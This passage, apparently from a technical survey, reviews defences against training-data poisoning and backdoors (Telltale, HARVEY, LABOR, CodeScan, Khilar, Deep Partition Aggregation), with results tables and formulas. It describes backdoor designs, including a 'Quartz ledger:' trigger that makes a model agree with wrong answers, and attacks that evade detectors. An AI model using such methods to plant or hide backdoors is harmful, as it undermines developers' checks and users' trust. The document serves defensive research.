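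Telltale keeps only the part of each curve after the model has largely finished learning, where the differences are clearer. A small neural network compresses the curve, and a Fourier transform describes its fluctuations as a mixture of fast and slow waves. DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm, then groups the results. Unlike k-means, it does not have to split the data in two, so it can leave a clean dataset as a single group.

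The table shows results on CIFAR-10.

| Type of poison | Share of the data | Poison found | Clean samples wrongly removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Same visible patch on every image | 1% | 99.9% | 0.17% |
| Slight warping of the whole image | 5% | 97.3% | 0.22% |
| Different faint noise on each image | 1% | 97.2% | 0.23% |
| Specially optimised pattern with correct labels | 0.05% | 96.0% | 0.61% |
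| Trigger that works on only one class, with cover samples | 1% | 97.4% | 0.31% |
| Partial triggers with cover samples | 0.3% | 95.3% | 1.97% |

The last row is Adaptive-Blend, the attack by Qi and colleagues that SPECTRE almost entirely missed. Telltale found about 143 of the 150 poison images and wrongly removed about 980 clean ones. Gao and colleagues give no attack success rate after retraining, but the seven or so poison images that remain are probably too few for the attack to work, since it succeeded only 18.1% of the time with 50.

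Telltale needs no reserve of clean data, and the developer does not have to know what share of the data is poisoned. On a dataset without poison, it removed 1.24% of the samples. However, it depends on every part of its pipeline. In one test, the false-positive rate rose from 0.17% to 35.3% without the compression step and to 40.1% without the Fourier transform. Adaptive-Blend was designed to defeat filters that use internal vectors, so its failure against Telltale does not show how Telltale would handle poison designed to imitate clean loss curves.

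The method also needs many passes through the data. The models in these CIFAR-10 tests trained for 120 to 400 passes, whereas a language model may train on each pretraining document only once. A developer would have to save many versions of the model during training and measure every document's loss on each. Gao and colleagues got good results with text classifiers on film reviews and short questions, but they did not test models that generate text.

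### Learning the backdoor on purpose

*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025) presents HARVEY, which also uses the loss but trains a model to specialise in the backdoor. After an ordinary training run, HARVEY selects the half of the samples with the lowest loss, which should contain most of the poison. It then trains a new model on that half and makes it unlearn the other half by pushing its answers on those samples away from their labels. It repeats this with smaller and more heavily poisoned selections.

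To separate the samples, it uses the loss

*C*(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the probability that the specialised model gives to the sample's label and *C* is a constant. The cut-off is *C* / 2, so the filter suspects a sample if *p* is above one half. An earlier version of the specialised model then helps to recover clean samples from the suspected group, and the final model trains on everything the filter considers clean.

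Across six attacks, two image datasets and three types of network, the attack success rate after filtering stayed below 2%. One of the attacks generated a different trigger for each image. On CIFAR-10, the filter found at least 98.5% of the poisoned samples, but between 17% and 50% of the samples it removed were clean. The whole procedure took 0.95 hours, compared with 0.52 hours for ordinary training.

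Most of these tests used 10% poison. The method relies on poison being easier to learn than clean data, but Gao and colleagues found cases where it was not. When the trigger worked on only one class and the attacker used cover samples, poison often had a higher loss than clean data. Poison that used the optimised pattern with correct labels always did. Cover samples also make partial triggers hard to detect, so HARVEY's results may not apply to those triggers. Zhao and Wressnegger did not include a split trigger in their main tests.

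### Comparing the label with the content

A picture of a dog that an attacker has labelled "aeroplane" still looks like a dog, whatever trigger it contains. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Just a little human intelligence feedback!*, use this in a filter called LABOR. One model learns from the labels to classify the samples. A separate algorithm ignores the labels and sorts the samples by content into as many clusters as there are classes. A person looks at up to 20 samples from each cluster and names its class. LABOR removes every sample whose cluster name differs from the classifier's prediction.

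The person takes a majority vote among the samples they inspect. If each sample has a probability *p* of belonging to the cluster's main class, the probability of a correct majority among *n* samples is

Σ (*n* choose *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where the sum runs over every *k* greater than *n* / 2. With *p* = 80% and *n* = 15, this is 99.6%. Naming ten clusters therefore takes about 150 quick judgements, however large the dataset is.

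The clusters are much less reliable for judging individual samples. On CIFAR-10 with about 500 poison images, LABOR removed 5,253 images, so at least nine in ten of them were clean. The attack success rate fell from 99.7% to 11.7%, and accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 93.0% to 92.7%.

Varied triggers made little difference to LABOR. When each image had its own faint noise pattern, filtering cut the attack success rate from 93.3% to 12.4%, though it removed 28,579 of 100,000 images. In another test, the attacker used four black squares, each in a different corner. Any one of them activated the backdoor more than 99% of the time before filtering and at most 11.7% afterwards. Each square was a complete trigger. Luo and colleagues did not test a trigger split into pieces, but the principle should still apply if the poisoned images have wrong labels and recognisable content.

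Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not apply to poison with correct labels, such as the hidden-trigger images of Saha and colleagues. The method also needs classes that an algorithm can roughly separate without labels. Text generation usually has no such classes, and an unsuitable answer to a question is harder to define than a wrong label, such as "aeroplane" on an image of a dog.

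### Searching a finished model for the payload

A developer can also look for the backdoor in the finished model, where the complete payload may appear even if no training sample contains it. CodeScan (Yan et al., 2026) does this for models that write code. It runs the model without needing the training data, the trigger or access to the model's parameters. The developer must first list the vulnerabilities to look for and supply ordinary, unfinished pieces of code relevant to each one. The tests used 20 of these prompts per vulnerability.

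CodeScan relies on a poisoned model's tendency to finish the payload once it has begun. If the payload is "Paint the boat teal", as in the earlier harmless example, a scanner could add "Paint" to 20 unrelated prompts and check whether the model keeps writing "the boat teal". The scanner has to try every token in a vocabulary because the payload's first token isn't known in advance.

Code adds two difficulties. A model may write the same payload with different variable names, and it may also write the same harmless phrase again and again because programmers do. For the first problem, CodeScan turns each line into its grammatical structure and replaces names and values with placeholders. It then groups the completions by structure. One group stands out if it has more than five members and is at least twice as large as the next. If no group does, CodeScan computes the entropy

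*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of completions in group *i*. Entropy is highest when all the groups are the same size. If it exceeds 85% of that maximum, CodeScan does not follow the completions any further, and otherwise it keeps the two largest groups. For the second problem, GPT-5 mini checks whether the repeated code contains the vulnerability in question.

Yan and colleagues tested CodeScan on 117 models with 7 to 34 billion parameters and report detection accuracy above 97%. A poisoned model counted as detected only if CodeScan also recovered code with the right vulnerability. In a separate test, they gave CodeScan the payload's first token.

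| Vulnerability | Poisoned models | Correct payloads from CodeScan | Correct payloads from BAIT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Web pages that can carry an intruder's script | 30 | 28 | 10 |
| Connections that skip a security check | 30 | 30 | 14 |
| Programs open to every network | 24 | 24 | 12 |

BAIT is an older scanner that looks for repeated tokens instead of repeated structures. CodeScan's two mistakes were both on models poisoned with TrojanPuzzle, the two that left the gap in the payload empty when the prompt did not contain the trigger. Replacing part of a payload can therefore hide it from a scan of the model as well as from a search of the data, although CodeScan still succeeded with the other ten TrojanPuzzle models in this test.

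The scan can take a lot of computation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 20 prompts, a clean model would have to write a million short completions for each vulnerability, though the scan stops early if it finds a payload. It also can't find a vulnerability missing from the list, or a payload that is not a vulnerability. A positive result does not identify the poison samples, so the developer still has to search the training data for the recovered code or discard the model.

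### Reading the trigger from the parameters

Khilar looks for the trigger instead of the payload, without running the suspect model. The method compares the parameters of a fine-tuned model with those of a trusted one. If fine-tuning has made a certain word a trigger, the model's early layers should respond unusually strongly to that word.

For each token *k* in the vocabulary, the method takes the vector that represents the token at a given layer and multiplies it by the change in that layer's parameters. The length of the result, σ(*k*), shows how much fine-tuning changed the layer's response to the token. This number is misleading on its own, because any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others. In two unrelated clean models, the values for all tokens had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token with its usual value:

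*z*(*k*) = (σ(*k*) − μ(*k*)) / *s*(*k*)

Here μ(*k*) and *s*(*k*) are the average and standard deviation of σ(*k*) in comparisons between clean fine-tuned models. For example, a common word might score 8 in the suspect model and average 7.9 in clean ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so its *z* is 0.2. A rarer word that scores 3 against a clean average of 1, with a standard deviation of 0.2, has a *z* of 10 and is far more suspicious.

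In one example, the trigger was the phrase "Quartz ledger:" and the payload was agreement with the user's wrong answer. The method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. Across two small language models, it identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counted. It worked even though the training data also included phrases that shared some of the trigger's wording but had honest answers, much like cover samples.

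Khilar also tested attackers who control the training run. In one attack, the attacker left many early layers untouched during poisoning, then filled them with harmless changes, and the method failed on all 16 models. In another, the attacker trained the model to keep the trigger's score low, and the method failed on both backdoors at every setting. Someone who can only add samples to a dataset cannot do either directly, so these failures matter more for a model from an untrusted supplier than for poison in a developer's own data.

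For dataset cleansing, the method is useful because it supplies a word to search for. A developer who learns that "ledger" is suspicious can look up every sample that contains it, even if the attacker has varied the rest of the phrase. But the poisoned samples may not contain the word if the attacker left the trigger out. The method also ignores punctuation, numbers and very short words, and has no obvious way to identify a trigger such as input length. It requires the original model and about five clean fine-tuned versions of it. Khilar used models with fewer than a billion parameters and a simple task about capital cities, so the method's performance on larger models and realistic data is unknown.

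### Limiting what each sample can do

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into *k* separate groups and trains one classifier on each, without trying to find the backdoor. All *k* classifiers then vote on each new input. A fixed formula assigns each sample to a group from that sample's content alone, so adding a poison sample cannot move any other sample. Each added or removed sample therefore affects one classifier and at most one vote.

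Suppose 50 classifiers vote on an image, with 31 for "cat" and 19 for "dog". Changing one vote from "cat" to "dog" narrows the lead by two. After six changes the vote is tied at 25 to 25, and the method settles ties in favour of the class with the lower number. The number of added or removed samples that the result is certain to survive is

ρ = ⌊(*n*₁ − *n*₂ − *t*) / 2⌋

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the votes for the winner and its closest rival, *t* is 0 if the winner would win a tie and 1 if the rival would, and the half-brackets mean rounding down. In this example, ρ is six if "cat" wins ties and five if "dog" does. Altering an existing sample counts as removing one and adding another, since the new version may land in a different group. The vote is therefore certain to survive only three altered samples, or two if "dog" wins ties.

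The guarantee holds whatever the poison looks like, including split triggers, replaced parts and samples that never show the trigger. It also covers test inputs with a trigger, provided the trigger does not work on models trained without poison (*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, 2023).

Accuracy falls because each classifier trains on only a small part of the data. The last column of the table shows how many samples can be added or removed with half of the test images still certain to be classified correctly.

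| Dataset | Classifiers | Accuracy without poison | Samples tolerated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |

Digits are so simple that a classifier can learn a fair amount from 50 images. CIFAR-10 is harder, and using more classifiers there made both the accuracy and the guarantee worse. Nine samples is far fewer than the 150 poison images in the attacks by Qi and colleagues. An ordinary network can classify about 94% of CIFAR-10 correctly.

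Levine and Feizi tested only image classifiers, and the numbers are even less favourable for language models. To guarantee a result against 250 poison documents, a developer would need at least 500 models, and they would all have to agree. Splitting a dataset of 260 billion tokens among 500 models would give each one 520 million, less than a tenth of the smallest dataset that Souly and colleagues used. The developer would also have to run all 500 models for every answer.

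The protection may be better in practice than the guarantee, which counts a model as compromised once it receives one poison sample. In the experiments of Souly and colleagues, 100 documents were not enough to plant a backdoor. If 250 poisoned documents were spread over 500 groups, most models would receive one or none. An attacker who knew the grouping formula could send them all to a few groups, but would then control only a few votes.

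Later work has improved the method without removing the trade-off. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantees by changing how samples are assigned to models, with each sample used in several. There may be little room for much larger gains. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that if its central conjecture is true and each model learns as efficiently as possible from its data, voting methods of this kind are already within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee.

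Khaddaj and colleagues point out that these guarantees rest on the assumption that common features are enough to classify most inputs well. Real datasets also contain rare features that matter. If only 20 photographs show a certain breed of dog, at most 20 of the 500 models train on them, and the rest can outvote those models just as they would outvote 20 models with a backdoor.
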